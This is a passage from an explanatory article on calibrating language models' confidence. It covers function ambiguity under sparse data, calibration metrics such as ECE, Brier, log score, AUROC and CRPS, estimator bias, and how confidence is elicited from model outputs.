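# Calibration of language models, and the ambiguity among functions that fit the data

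## Two questions about a confident prediction

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often its forecasts at that confidence are right. A weather service is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when it forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Researchers apply the same standard to language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text. A model's confidence is the probability it gives, in any form, that its answer is right.

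A confident prediction raises two questions. The first is whether predictions made with that level of confidence are right as often as it implies. The second is whether the data available to the model justified so much confidence. The answers can differ, especially when there is little data. A pupil who sees 2 and 4 may feel certain that 6 comes next and be right, even though 8 would continue the sequence just as well.

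Scientists and engineers face this situation when every measurement is expensive. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) studied language models as surrogates, which predict the result of an experiment before anyone runs it. A program that chooses the next experiment needs both a good prediction from its surrogate and an estimate of how far the true result might be from that prediction.

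### Predicting from examples in a prompt

Training adjusts a language model's internal parameters until it predicts text well. The parameters then stay fixed, but the model can still pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, the text that a user supplies. This is called in-context learning. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 without changing its parameters, giving it an instruction alone (zero-shot), one worked example (one-shot), or as many examples as the prompt could hold, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses translation as an example. The prompt contains a few Chinese words with their English equivalents, and the model continues the pattern for a new word.

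The examples can also be numbers. In their basic prompt, Lei and Cooper tell the model that it is a function approximator, list a few pairs of x and y from an unknown function, and ask it to answer with only the value of y at a new x. The model then assigns probabilities to the digits that could come next, so a single prompt defines a distribution over many possible answers.

*LLM Processes* (Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to understand such a distribution. One is to suppose that the model has something like beliefs about the number, which repeated sampling reveals. The other is to treat the model as a device that outputs a valid distribution, and judge it by how well it does on test cases. Lei and Cooper use "belief" to mean the predictions a model returns, and make no claim about its inner state.

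Even fairly small models predict numbers well in this way. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) drew random curves from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions, and gave Qwen-3 models between 0 and 49 noisy points from each curve. As the number of points grew, the models' average error fell towards that of a standard statistical method that had the correct distribution from the start. It also stayed well below the error expected from copying the y value of the nearest known x. With only a few points, though, any learner has to fill the gaps with assumptions, and the question about evidence begins to matter.

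### Realised error and calibration

Realised error is how wrong a prediction turns out to be once the true answer is known. For a numerical prediction, it can be the distance from the true value. For a question with one right answer, it is whether the model answered incorrectly.

We can measure the error of a single prediction, but calibration is a property of a set of predictions. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the usual definition: a classifier that is 80% confident on a set of inputs should be correct on 80% of them. They stress that this depends on which questions are in the set, so a model that is calibrated on trivia may not be calibrated on school mathematics. One correct answer at 99% confidence is therefore weak evidence of calibration, because a model that is right on only half of its 99% answers will still produce many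 correct ones.

Statisticians have long known that a well-calibrated forecaster can still be a poor one. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gives the example of someone who forecasts the long-term frequency of rain every day. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but no one can use them to tell whether tomorrow will be wetter than today. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) likewise distinguish calibration from accuracy and informativeness, but add that a calibrated model does provide reliable guarantees about performance.

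When data are sparse, the model usually commits to one answer even though the data allow several. Dawid's forecaster has the opposite problem of being too vague.

### Four rules that fit two observations

Suppose a model receives two values of an unknown function, f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, and has to predict f(2). The function must be one of four rules: x, x², x³, or x mod 2 (the remainder after dividing x by 2).

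| Rule | Value at 0 | Value at 1 | Value at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| x² | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| x³ | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| x mod 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The four rules form the reference family, which is the set of functions considered possible before any observations. The consistent set contains the members of the family that agree with every observation. Here it contains all four, so the problem is underdetermined, meaning that more than one function fits the data. Residual ambiguity is how far the members of the consistent set disagree at a given input. The four rules agree at x = 1, so there is no residual ambiguity there, but at x = 2 their values range from 0 to 8.

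Suppose the model answers 2 with 99% confidence. If the true rule is x, the realised error is zero, and a scorer who looks only at the outcome will see a confident, correct answer. Yet the other three candidates also fit both observations, and each gives a value other than 2. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, describe the same kind of luck in models that work through a series of experiments. A model that puts all its weight on one hypothesis after a single experiment may happen to be right, and may even beat an ideal reasoner on that run. Over many runs, it will sometimes rule out the truth, and the ideal reasoner does better on average.

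The choice of reference family matters because without one the observations place no limit on f(2). For any number c, the function x + c·x(x − 1) passes through both observed points, since the second term vanishes at 0 and at 1. Setting c = 0 gives x, and setting c = 1 gives x². At x = 2 the function equals 2 + 2c, which can be any number. Chan and Cotterell (2026) similarly note in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* that infinitely many computer programs reproduce any finite set of examples and then diverge on new inputs. Choosing among them requires something besides the data.

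### Bayes' rule over functions

In Bayesian statistics that something is the prior, the weights given to the functions before the data arrive. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the weights after the data. When the observations contain no noise, the rule takes a very simple form. Write p(f) for the prior weight of function f, D for the observations, and fit(f, D) for a quantity that equals 1 if f agrees with every observation and 0 if it misses even one. Then

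p(f | D) = p(f) · fit(f, D) ÷ (the sum of p(g) · fit(g, D) over all functions g in the family).

The numerator is 0 for every function that the data contradict. The denominator rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1 without changing their ratios. The chapter *Bayesian Learning* in Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) works through the case of equal prior weights for a finite family that includes the true function. Each remaining function then has a weight of 1 divided by the number of remaining functions.

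Adding a fifth rule, 2x, to the family shows both steps. We give each of the five rules a prior weight of one fifth. The new rule fits the first observation but predicts 2 at x = 1, which contradicts the second, so its weight drops to zero. The remaining four weights sum to four fifths, and dividing each by four fifths gives one quarter. In the original family of four, the prior weights are already one quarter, and the two observations don't change them.

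A forecast for a new input follows by averaging over the functions. The posterior predictive gives each possible value y the total weight of the functions that produce it:

p(y | x, D) = the sum of p(f | D) over all functions f with f(x) = y.

At x = 2 the four rules produce four different values, so 0, 2, 4 and 8 each receive a probability of one quarter. At x = 0.5, x and x mod 2 both equal 0.5, so that value receives one half, while 0.25 and 0.125 receive one quarter each. Averaging over the weights gives a full distribution. Reducing it to its mean can mislead, because the mean at x = 2 is 3.5, which none of the rules produces.

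Compared with this forecast, 99% confidence in the answer 2 is far too high. Bayes' rule could still produce it, but only if the prior already gave the rule x a weight of 99%. All four rules fit both observations, so the data don't favor any of them, and the model's confidence in x must come from its assumptions.

The questions about outcomes and evidence have the same answer in one case, when someone draws the true rule at random from the four, with equal chances. Forecasts of one quarter will then come true a quarter of the time. Dawid proved more generally that a forecaster who updates by the laws of probability expects to be well calibrated. But this expectation rests on the forecaster's own probabilities. Dawid notes that such a forecaster must completely discount the possibility of being miscalibrated, however strong the evidence.

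### Where the prior comes from

High confidence from a few examples can be justified. Tenenbaum (1999), in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, showed eight people the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64 and asked which other numbers below 100 belonged to the same concept. They overwhelmingly accepted the powers of two and rejected everything else, although "even numbers" and "all numbers under 80" fit the data equally well, as did odder rules such as "all powers of two, except 32 or 4".

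Tenenbaum's explanation assumes that the participants saw random members of the concept. Four random even numbers would hardly ever all be powers of two, so the examples are thousands of times more probable if the concept is "powers of two" than if it is "even numbers", and it is reasonable to be nearly certain of the first over the second. A rule such as "powers of two except 32" covers even fewer numbers, so only its low prior weight can make it less probable than "powers of two". In the four-rule problem, the sampling argument doesn't favor any rule, because somebody fixed the inputs 0 and 1 in advance and every rule reproduces the outputs exactly.

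A language model's prior comes from its training and the wording of the prompt. Nobody writes it down, so experimenters have to infer it from the model's behaviour. Akata and colleagues found that the predictions of Qwen-3 models matched rough curves better than smooth ones. Part of this pattern came from the measurement method, since a statistical learner built for smooth curves showed it too. After a correction, the models' predictions still favoured curves that vary over short distances.

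In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of wording. They built 25 tasks on formulas in which two inputs play different roles. In one, a beam's depth affects how far it bends much more than its width does. Every example in the prompt used equal depth and width, so the numbers fit two relations equally well, the formula itself and a version with the roles exchanged. Five models then predicted cases in which the two inputs differed, and their predictions followed the variable names. When the experimenters swapped the names but kept the numbers, the predictions shifted towards the opposite relation in 92.1% of 2,500 paired comparisons and reversed outright in 68.6%. With neutral labels, the models showed no overall preference for either relation.

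A correct prediction in such a task is correct because of the variable names, since the examples fit more than one function. Relying on the names often helps, because engineers usually label their variables properly, but it is risky when the names are misleading. Ma and colleagues measured the strength of this prior on a scale from 0, where the names have no effect, to 1, where the examples have no effect. The models ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash. In a task about the shear strength of soil, predictions followed the names even when all five examples contradicted them. The models returned a single number each time, so these experiments show which function the prior favoured but not how confident the models were in it.

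Four of the five models changed their predictions in a way consistent with Bayesian updating as contradicting examples accumulated. Other tests gave mixed results. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's forecasts drift when it extends the data with its own samples, which a Bayesian learner's forecasts should not do. The models passed over short stretches but failed over longer ones. Filbry and colleagues found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in a prompt, but come much closer to following it once they can reason step by step and run code. It is therefore safer to use Bayes' rule to judge a model's confidence than to explain how the model arrives at it.

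Lei and Cooper argue that checking calibration against actual errors is incomplete when data are sparse, because a prediction can be accurate and still overconfident if many other functions fit the same observations. They therefore compare a model's uncertainty with the ambiguity that remains among the functions that fit the data, and ask whether the model is less sure at inputs where those functions disagree more.

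## Measuring confidence against realised error

Researchers usually check a model's confidence against outcomes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the standard measures need only the model's confidence in each answer and a judgement of whether that answer was right.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers with a confidence of 0.9, and four are right. It gives the other five with a confidence of 0.6, and three are right. Its overall accuracy is 70%.

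### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A model's confidence often takes many values, so the diagram groups answers with similar confidence into bins. Each bin becomes one point, with its average confidence on the horizontal axis and its share of right answers on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. The ten answers give one point below the diagonal, at confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8, and one on it, where both are 0.6.

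The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into a single number. Write N for the number of answers, n_b for the number in bin b, acc_b for the share of those that are right, and conf_b for their average confidence. Then

ECE = the sum over all bins of (n_b ÷ N) · |acc_b − conf_b|.

Each bin in the example holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 · 0.1 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.05. On average, the model's confidence differs from its accuracy by five percentage points. The ECE doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. If all five answers at 0.9 had been right, the model would have been underconfident, but the ECE would still be 0.05. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases by splitting the error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part, which add up to the total.

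Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity’s Last Exam*, used a root-mean-square version for a set of very hard academic questions, on which each model states its confidence as a percentage:

RMS calibration error = the square root of the sum over all bins of (n_b ÷ N) · (acc_b − conf_b)².

For the ten answers, this is the square root of 0.5 · 0.01, or 0.071. Squaring gives more weight to large gaps, so the result is never smaller than the ECE from the same bins. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, chose the squared form because it is more sensitive to extremely miscalibrated predictions, which tend to do more harm in applications.

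Calibration errors with the same name can be computed with different bins, so a comparison between benchmarks should start with how each one formed its bins. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard uses code by Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) with its default settings. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, describes sorting predictions by confidence and dividing them into bins of 100. *AssertBench* (2025) follows the same procedure with bins of 50, and *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of proofs in theoretical computer science, uses a setting of 40 for its 398 problems. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) instead describes the exam's measure as having 20 bins of equal width.

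Accuracy also affects calibration error. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right on 10% of them has an error of 80 percentage points. If a later version is equally confident but gets half of the answers right, the error falls to 40 points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that a model that is always wrong has no calibration error if it gives 0% confidence in every answer. The error would be 100 points if a model with the same confidence were always right.

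### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score grades each answer separately, so it needs no bins. Write c for the confidence in an answer, and y for the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

Brier score = the average over all answers of (c − y)².

A lower score is better. At a confidence of 0.9, each of the four right answers adds 0.01 and the wrong one adds 0.81, for a total of 0.85. At 0.6, each of the three right answers adds 0.16 and each of the two wrong ones adds 0.36, for a total of 1.20. The two totals sum to 2.05, and dividing by the ten answers gives a score of 0.205.

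The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probabilities. To see why, suppose an answer has a true chance q of being right and the model reports c. The expected score is

q · (1 − c)² + (1 − q) · c² = (c − q)² + q · (1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared term is smallest when c equals q. ECE doesn't have this property. Matta and colleagues note that a model can reach zero calibration error by reporting its overall accuracy every time, much like Dawid's rain forecaster. In our example, the model would report 0.7 ten times and get a Brier score of 0.210, slightly worse than 0.205.

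A decomposition that Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, credit to Murphy (1973) explains the difference. When all answers in a bin share the same confidence, the Brier score equals

reliability − resolution + outcome variance.

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Despite the name, a lower value is better. It is the square of the RMS calibration error, which here is 0.005.

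Resolution is the average squared difference between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy. The two bins have accuracies of 80% and 60%, each 10 percentage points from the overall 70%, so resolution is 0.010. It measures how well the model's confidence separates answers more likely to be right from those less likely to be right, and a higher value lowers the score.

Outcome variance is the overall accuracy multiplied by the overall error rate, here 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.210. It depends only on how often the model is right. The score is miscalibration minus resolution plus outcome variance, or 0.005 − 0.010 + 0.210 = 0.205. The model that always reports 0.7 removes the 0.005 of miscalibration but also loses the 0.010 of resolution, so its score worsens to 0.210.

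*AugMix* uses an equivalent split of the Brier score into the squared RMS calibration error and a remainder called refinement. For the ten answers, these are 0.005 and 0.200. Refinement is the score that would remain if someone corrected the confidences without changing the bins, here by replacing 0.9 with 0.8. Miscalibration accounts for only a small part of this Brier score, so a better score does not by itself show better calibration. The model may instead be more accurate, or better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

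The log score is another proper scoring rule. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred, so an answer with confidence c scores −ln(c) if it is right and −ln(1 − c) if it is wrong. The main difference from the Brier score is that the log score penalises confident mistakes more heavily. A wrong answer scores 2.3 at a confidence of 0.9, 4.6 at 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999, whereas its Brier score cannot exceed 1. A single wrong answer at a confidence of 1 makes the average log score infinite.

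Whether the log score's severity is useful depends on the application. If a system acts automatically on answers above 99%, the difference between 0.99 and 0.999 matters, but it barely changes the Brier score. But a few extreme mistakes, or a few errors in the answer key, can dominate an average log score. Lin and colleagues describe the log score as the standard score for whole sequences from language models.

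### How bins and sample size bias the estimate

Ten answers are far too few to judge calibration. If a model gives five answers at 0.9, the closest it can get to 90% correct is four right (80%) or five right (100%), so the measured gap in that bin is at least 0.1 even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Over many repetitions, a perfectly calibrated model that gives five answers at 0.9 and five at 0.6 would have an average ECE of about 0.14. The 0.05 in our example is well below that, so it is no evidence of miscalibration.

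*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) distinguishes two sources of error in binned estimates. Sampling noise shifts each bin's accuracy by chance, and because ECE takes absolute values, these shifts usually raise the estimate instead of cancelling out. Binning can lower the estimate, because overconfidence and underconfidence within the same bin offset each other. Suppose four of the five answers at 0.6 had been right instead of three. With two bins, the ECE would be 0.5 · 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.15. With all ten answers in a single bin, the average confidence would be 0.75 and the accuracy 0.80, so the ECE would be 0.05.

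Using more bins reduces the miscalibration hidden by averaging within each bin, but it increases sampling error because each bin holds fewer answers. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) reaches a related result for squared error. Even with unlimited data, the binned error is at most as large as the true error, and the extra bias from sampling fades only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers.

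To measure the bias, Roelofs and colleagues simulated models whose true calibration error they knew, using confidence values that resembled those of real image classifiers. In one test, they drew 200 predictions at a time from a perfectly calibrated model and computed ECE with 15 bins of equal width. Across a million repetitions, the estimates were systematically large, although the true error was zero. Bins with equal numbers of predictions gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width. The classifiers were usually very confident, so equal-width bins put most predictions in the top bin and left the others nearly empty. Language models that give most of their answers with 90% confidence or more will probably cause the same problem.

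The bias makes it harder to detect miscalibration and to choose a method of correcting it. In another simulation, Roelofs and colleagues needed more than 10,000 samples to detect a miscalibration of 2%. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only miscalibration above 10%. They also used different estimators to choose among three methods of correcting the confidences of ten image classifiers. Their own estimator uses bins of equal size and keeps adding bins as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. It led to the best choice for seven of the ten classifiers, compared with three for ordinary binned ECE.

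Debiased estimators subtract the part of the error that chance alone would produce. For squared error, a common version subtracts acc_b · (1 − acc_b) ÷ (n_b − 1) from the squared gap in each bin. In the example, this correction is 0.04 in the 0.9 bin and 0.06 in the 0.6 bin, or 0.05 on average. Subtracting it from the reliability of 0.005 gives an estimate of −0.045. The estimate can be negative even though the true squared error can't, and a negative value means the observed gaps are smaller than chance would typically produce.

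*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) recommends the debiased estimate of calibration error for testing whether a model is calibrated, because the ordinary estimate leads researchers to reject well-calibrated models too often. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) notes that the ordinary estimate may also be too high by different amounts for different models, which can distort comparisons between them. It gives a closed-form correction for squared error but has to approximate the correction for absolute error.

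Smooth ECE uses no bins. It estimates accuracy at each confidence level from a weighted average of nearby answers, giving the closest ones the most weight, so a tiny change in confidence can't move an answer from one bin into another. The result still depends on how wide a range of confidence levels the average covers, which the method chooses automatically. Smoothing can also obscure real differences. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024), smooth diagrams still revealed the problems of one correction method but made it much harder to compare two others.

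Berta and colleagues instead measure how much correcting the confidences lowers a proper score, because fully correcting them lowers it by exactly the calibration error. In the example, replacing 0.9 with 0.8 lowers the Brier score from 0.205 to 0.200, a difference equal to the reliability of 0.005. They learn a correction from four fifths of the answers, measure the improvement on the remaining fifth, and repeat until every answer has been used for testing. A correction that only fits noise won't help on new answers, so noise no longer inflates the estimate. An imperfect correction misses some of the error, though, so on average the estimate is too low. They also proved that no unbiased estimator exists, even in a very simple setting.

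They compared the methods on 176 classifiers for yes-or-no outcomes, simulating the outcomes so that the true error was known. Most estimators that learned the correction from the same points they were tested on overestimated the absolute error on 69% to 98% of the simulated datasets. The versions of their own method overestimated it on 13% to 34%. Its default version typically recovered 84% of the true absolute error but only 37% of the true squared error. For absolute error, it did not differ significantly from ordinary ECE with bins of equal size, so the simple method remains a reasonable choice if the sample is large enough. These classifiers used tabular data and many were already well calibrated, so the exact percentages may not carry over to language models that are badly overconfident.

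### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

For some uses, the order of the confidences matters more than their values. A company that can check only half of a model's answers needs to know which half is more likely to be wrong. The most common measure of how well confidences rank answers is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

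The seven right and three wrong answers in the example form 21 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 8 pairs, the two are tied in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 3. AUROC counts each tie as half, so it is (8 + 5) ÷ 21, or 0.62.

A related approach is to accept only answers above a confidence threshold and measure their error rate. Accepting all ten answers gives an error rate of 30%, while accepting only those at 0.9 lowers it to 20%. Varying the threshold traces a risk–coverage curve, which shows the error rate for each share of answers accepted.

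The table compares four ways of assigning confidence to the same ten answers, seven of which are correct. We calculate calibration error by grouping answers with exactly the same confidence.

| Confidence given | ECE | RMS error | Brier score | AUROC | Error among the five most confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five answers, 0.6 for five | 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.205 | 0.62 | 20% |
| 0.99 for the first five, 0.69 for the others | 0.14 | 0.149 | 0.222 | 0.62 | 20% |
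| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 | 30% on average |
| 0.6 for right answers, 0.5 for wrong ones | 0.43 | 0.432 | 0.187 | 1.00 | 0% |

The second row adds 0.09 to every confidence. This nearly triples the ECE but doesn't change the AUROC, which, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, depends only on the order of the confidences. The third row is perfectly calibrated and useless for ranking. In the last row, the model separates right from wrong answers perfectly, yet its confidence in the right ones is far too low. This row has the worst calibration of the four but the best Brier score, because its resolution more than makes up for its miscalibration.

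A user who sees only one answer and has to decide whether to act on it needs the stated confidence to be accurate, so calibration matters most. For sorting a large batch of answers, a good ranking is enough, and a simple correction can often fix the confidence values later, though it can't create a ranking when the model gives every answer the same confidence.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, identify further problems with ranking measures. The area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected depends partly on how good the model is, because any ranking method looks good when nearly all the answers are right. AUROC also requires every answer to be either right or wrong, but free text usually gets a similarity score between 0 and 1, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. When Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo on trivia questions,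 the probability of the generated text looked like a worse measure of uncertainty than the alternatives with a cut-off below 0.2, but the best one with a cut-off above 0.8.

Huang and colleagues' alternative, rank-calibration, requires answers with lower uncertainty to have higher average correctness. If an answer's uncertainty is among the lowest 10%, its expected correctness should be among the highest 10%. For each answer, one can calculate the share of answers with uncertainty at least as low and the share with expected correctness at least as high. The rank-calibration error is the average absolute difference between these two shares. Huang and colleagues estimate it by grouping answers into bins of equal size, ranking the bins by uncertainty and by average correctness, and comparing the two rankings.

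This avoids the cut-off. It also works for scores that aren't probabilities, such as semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. ECE can't use such scores directly because they can exceed 100.

In the main example, the bin with higher confidence also has higher accuracy, so the rank-calibration error is zero while the ECE is 0.05. Huang and colleagues proved that, when answers are either right or wrong, any measure with no rank-calibration error can be rescaled into a perfectly calibrated confidence without changing the order. They also proved that the two errors can vary independently, since for any pair of values above 0 and up to 0.5, some confidence measure has the first as its rank-calibration error and the second as its ECE.

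By the same formula, a model that reports 0.7 every time has a rank-calibration error of zero, because it doesn't rank its answers. But its AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance, so its confidence is uninformative. A low rank-calibration error is therefore most useful alongside a measure of how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Forecasts of numbers

The surrogates that Lei and Cooper studied predict quantities, and a predicted quantity is rarely exactly right. The simplest check for such predictions is interval coverage. The model gives a range that should contain the true value with a certain probability, and the researcher counts how often it does. If a model gives 90% intervals for ten measurements and seven of the results fall inside, coverage is 70%. This is 20 percentage points too low, which suggests that the intervals are too narrow.

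Even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, seven or fewer of ten 90% intervals would contain the true value about 7% of the time, so a result of seven could be chance. Chance would not plausibly explain 70 out of 100. If the forecasts follow a bell curve around the right centre, 70% coverage from 90% intervals means the typical error is about 1.6 times as large as the model assumes.

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) extends this check to several confidence levels. The method sorts the questions by their true answers, divides them into groups of equal size, and finds the share of intervals in each group that contain the truth. It then takes the root-mean-square gap between these shares and the stated level, and averages the result over all levels. This grouping can reveal that a model's intervals are calibrated for small quantities but not for large ones. It can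 also make a good forecaster look worse, because unusually high results are more likely to lie above their intervals even when the forecasts are ideal.

Coverage does not measure the width of the intervals. A forecaster could give an infinitely wide range nine times out of ten and an extremely narrow one the tenth time, and reach 90% coverage without providing any useful information. Coverage also depends only on the two ends of each forecast, not on the probabilities in between.

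The probability integral transform uses the whole forecast distribution. For each forecast, it is the probability that the model gave to values at or below the actual result. If the model gave a 30% chance to results of 12 or less and the result was 12, the transform is 0.3. For calibrated forecasts of a continuous quantity, the transforms spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many cases.

A 90% interval that leaves out 5% at each end contains the results with transforms from 0.05 to 0.95. In the example, three of the ten values fall outside that range, where we would expect one. If misses keep occurring at both ends as more cases come in, a histogram of the values forms a U shape, and the forecasts are too narrow. A hump in the middle means that they are too wide. If nearly all the misses are at the top, the model is predicting values that are too low, and widening its intervals would not correct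 this.

An even histogram does not guarantee useful forecasts, because a model that always forecasts the long-run spread of results also produces one. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, takes both calibration and precision into account. For any value z, we can ask whether the result will be at or below z, and compute a Brier score for the model's forecast of that event. CRPS adds up these scores over all possible values of z:

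CRPS = the integral over z of (F(z) − H(z))²,

where F(z) is the probability that the model gives to results at or below z, and H(z) is 1 if the actual result is at or below z and 0 otherwise. The score has the same unit as the quantity itself, and lower is better. When a forecast puts all its probability on a single number, CRPS equals the distance between that number and the result. It is also a proper scoring rule.

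CRPS can be fairly insensitive to intervals that are too narrow. For the bell-curve forecasts whose 90% intervals cover only 70% of results, the expected CRPS is 0.93 in units of the model's stated standard deviation. Widening the forecasts until the 90% intervals cover 90% of results lowers it only to 0.90 in the same units. CRPS alone might make the two forecasters look nearly equal, so it makes sense to report coverage as well.

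A model that is certain without sufficient evidence can still get a better CRPS than one that spreads its probability, if its guess happens to be right. The four rules from the first section predict 0, 2, 4 and 8 at x = 2. If the true rule is x, a forecast that is certain of 2 has a CRPS of 0, while a forecast that gives each value a probability of one quarter has a CRPS of 0.875. If each rule is equally likely to be the true one, the spread-out forecast is better on average, with an expected CRPS of 1.625 against 2.5 for the certain forecast.

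## Reading confidence from a language model, and how well it matches error

Every score in the previous section takes a confidence as its input. To get one from a language model, researchers can read the probabilities the model assigns to its own text, sample many answers and see how often they agree, ask the model how sure it is, or train a separate estimator to predict whether an answer is right. The results can differ widely for the same answer because they are probabilities of different things.

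### Token probability

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(answer | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) · p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) · p(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) · …

The probability a language model assigns to an answer is the probability that it will produce exactly that text. On a multiple-choice question, this can also serve as the probability that the answer is right, because one letter stands for the whole answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe base models, which have been trained only to predict text, as reasonably well calibrated on such questions.

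The probability of a longer answer is harder to interpret. If an answer has ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, the whole text has a probability of only 0.35. Researchers often correct for length, here by taking the tenth root, which gives 0.9, but neither number is clearly the chance that the answer is right. Probability is also split among different wordings of the same answer. A model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.3 and "The capital of France is Paris" 0.2. The answer then has a total probability of 1, although no single wording has more than 0.5.

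Token probabilities also become less informative when a model reasons before it answers. Once it has written that the answer must be C, the letter C is almost certain to follow, however weak the reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* when they compared token probabilities with the confidence that models state in words. For GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, the two had similar calibration errors, but the token probabilities tended to be higher and were often slightly worse calibrated. The comparison left out OpenAI's o3 and the DeepSeek models because their providers did not supply usable token probabilities.

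### Agreement among repeated samples

A researcher can avoid the problem of wording by sampling many answers to the same question and grouping them by meaning. The model's confidence is then the largest group's share of the answers. If 35 of 50 answers name Paris, in whatever words, the confidence in Paris is 0.7. This estimates the probability that the model would name Paris if asked again. Nakkiran and colleagues call a model semantically calibrated if, over many questions, its most common answer is right as often as this confidence implies.

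Nobody trains base models to achieve this, so it needs an explanation. The one that Nakkiran and colleagues propose starts from the log score, which base models learn to minimise on their training text. Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 70% on a set of questions, but its most common answer is right on only 60% of them. It could improve its score by making every wording of that answer less likely, and everything else more likely, until the total probability of the answer is 60%. The part of the average log score that depends on this split would fall from

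−0.6 · ln(0.7) − 0.4 · ln(0.3) = 0.696

to

−0.6 · ln(0.6) − 0.4 · ln(0.4) = 0.673.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind can improve its score.

The rest of the explanation is less certain. It assumes that during training the model learns any such improvement that is easy for it to learn. Because the model writes one token at a time, making all the "Paris" answers less likely means changing its probabilities from the first token onwards. This is easy only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues proved weaker versions of these steps and then tested the predictions of the whole explanation.

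It predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. Step-by-step reasoning can break the calibration, because a model usually cannot predict its final answer before working it out. Training with rewards can break it too, because the model no longer minimises a proper score.

The tests covered four sets of trivia, factual and mathematical questions, with 50 samples per question. They included more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including models with under a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

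When base models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became underconfident. On school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many samples disagreed with it. If 60% of the samples give the right answer to each question, accuracy is 100% but confidence is only 60%.

In a further test, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes. Each add-on had to predict the distribution of the model's own answers from the question alone. The model was better calibrated where this distribution was easier to learn. The test can be run without knowing the correct answers, so it could help predict whether a model will be calibrated on questions that nobody has graded.

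Agreement between sampled answers can't reveal a consistent error, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 50 times gets a confidence of 100%. Sampling also multiplies the computation needed for each question, and grouping free text by meaning usually requires another language model, which can make mistakes. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory applies only to questions that resemble the training data, so miscalibration on a test built around common misconceptions would not contradict it.

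### Stated confidence in numbers

The simplest method is to ask the model for the probability, as a percentage, that its answer is right. This works even when the provider hides the token probabilities, and it needs only one answer. But the model generates this percentage as text, and it need not match the token probabilities or the agreement among samples.

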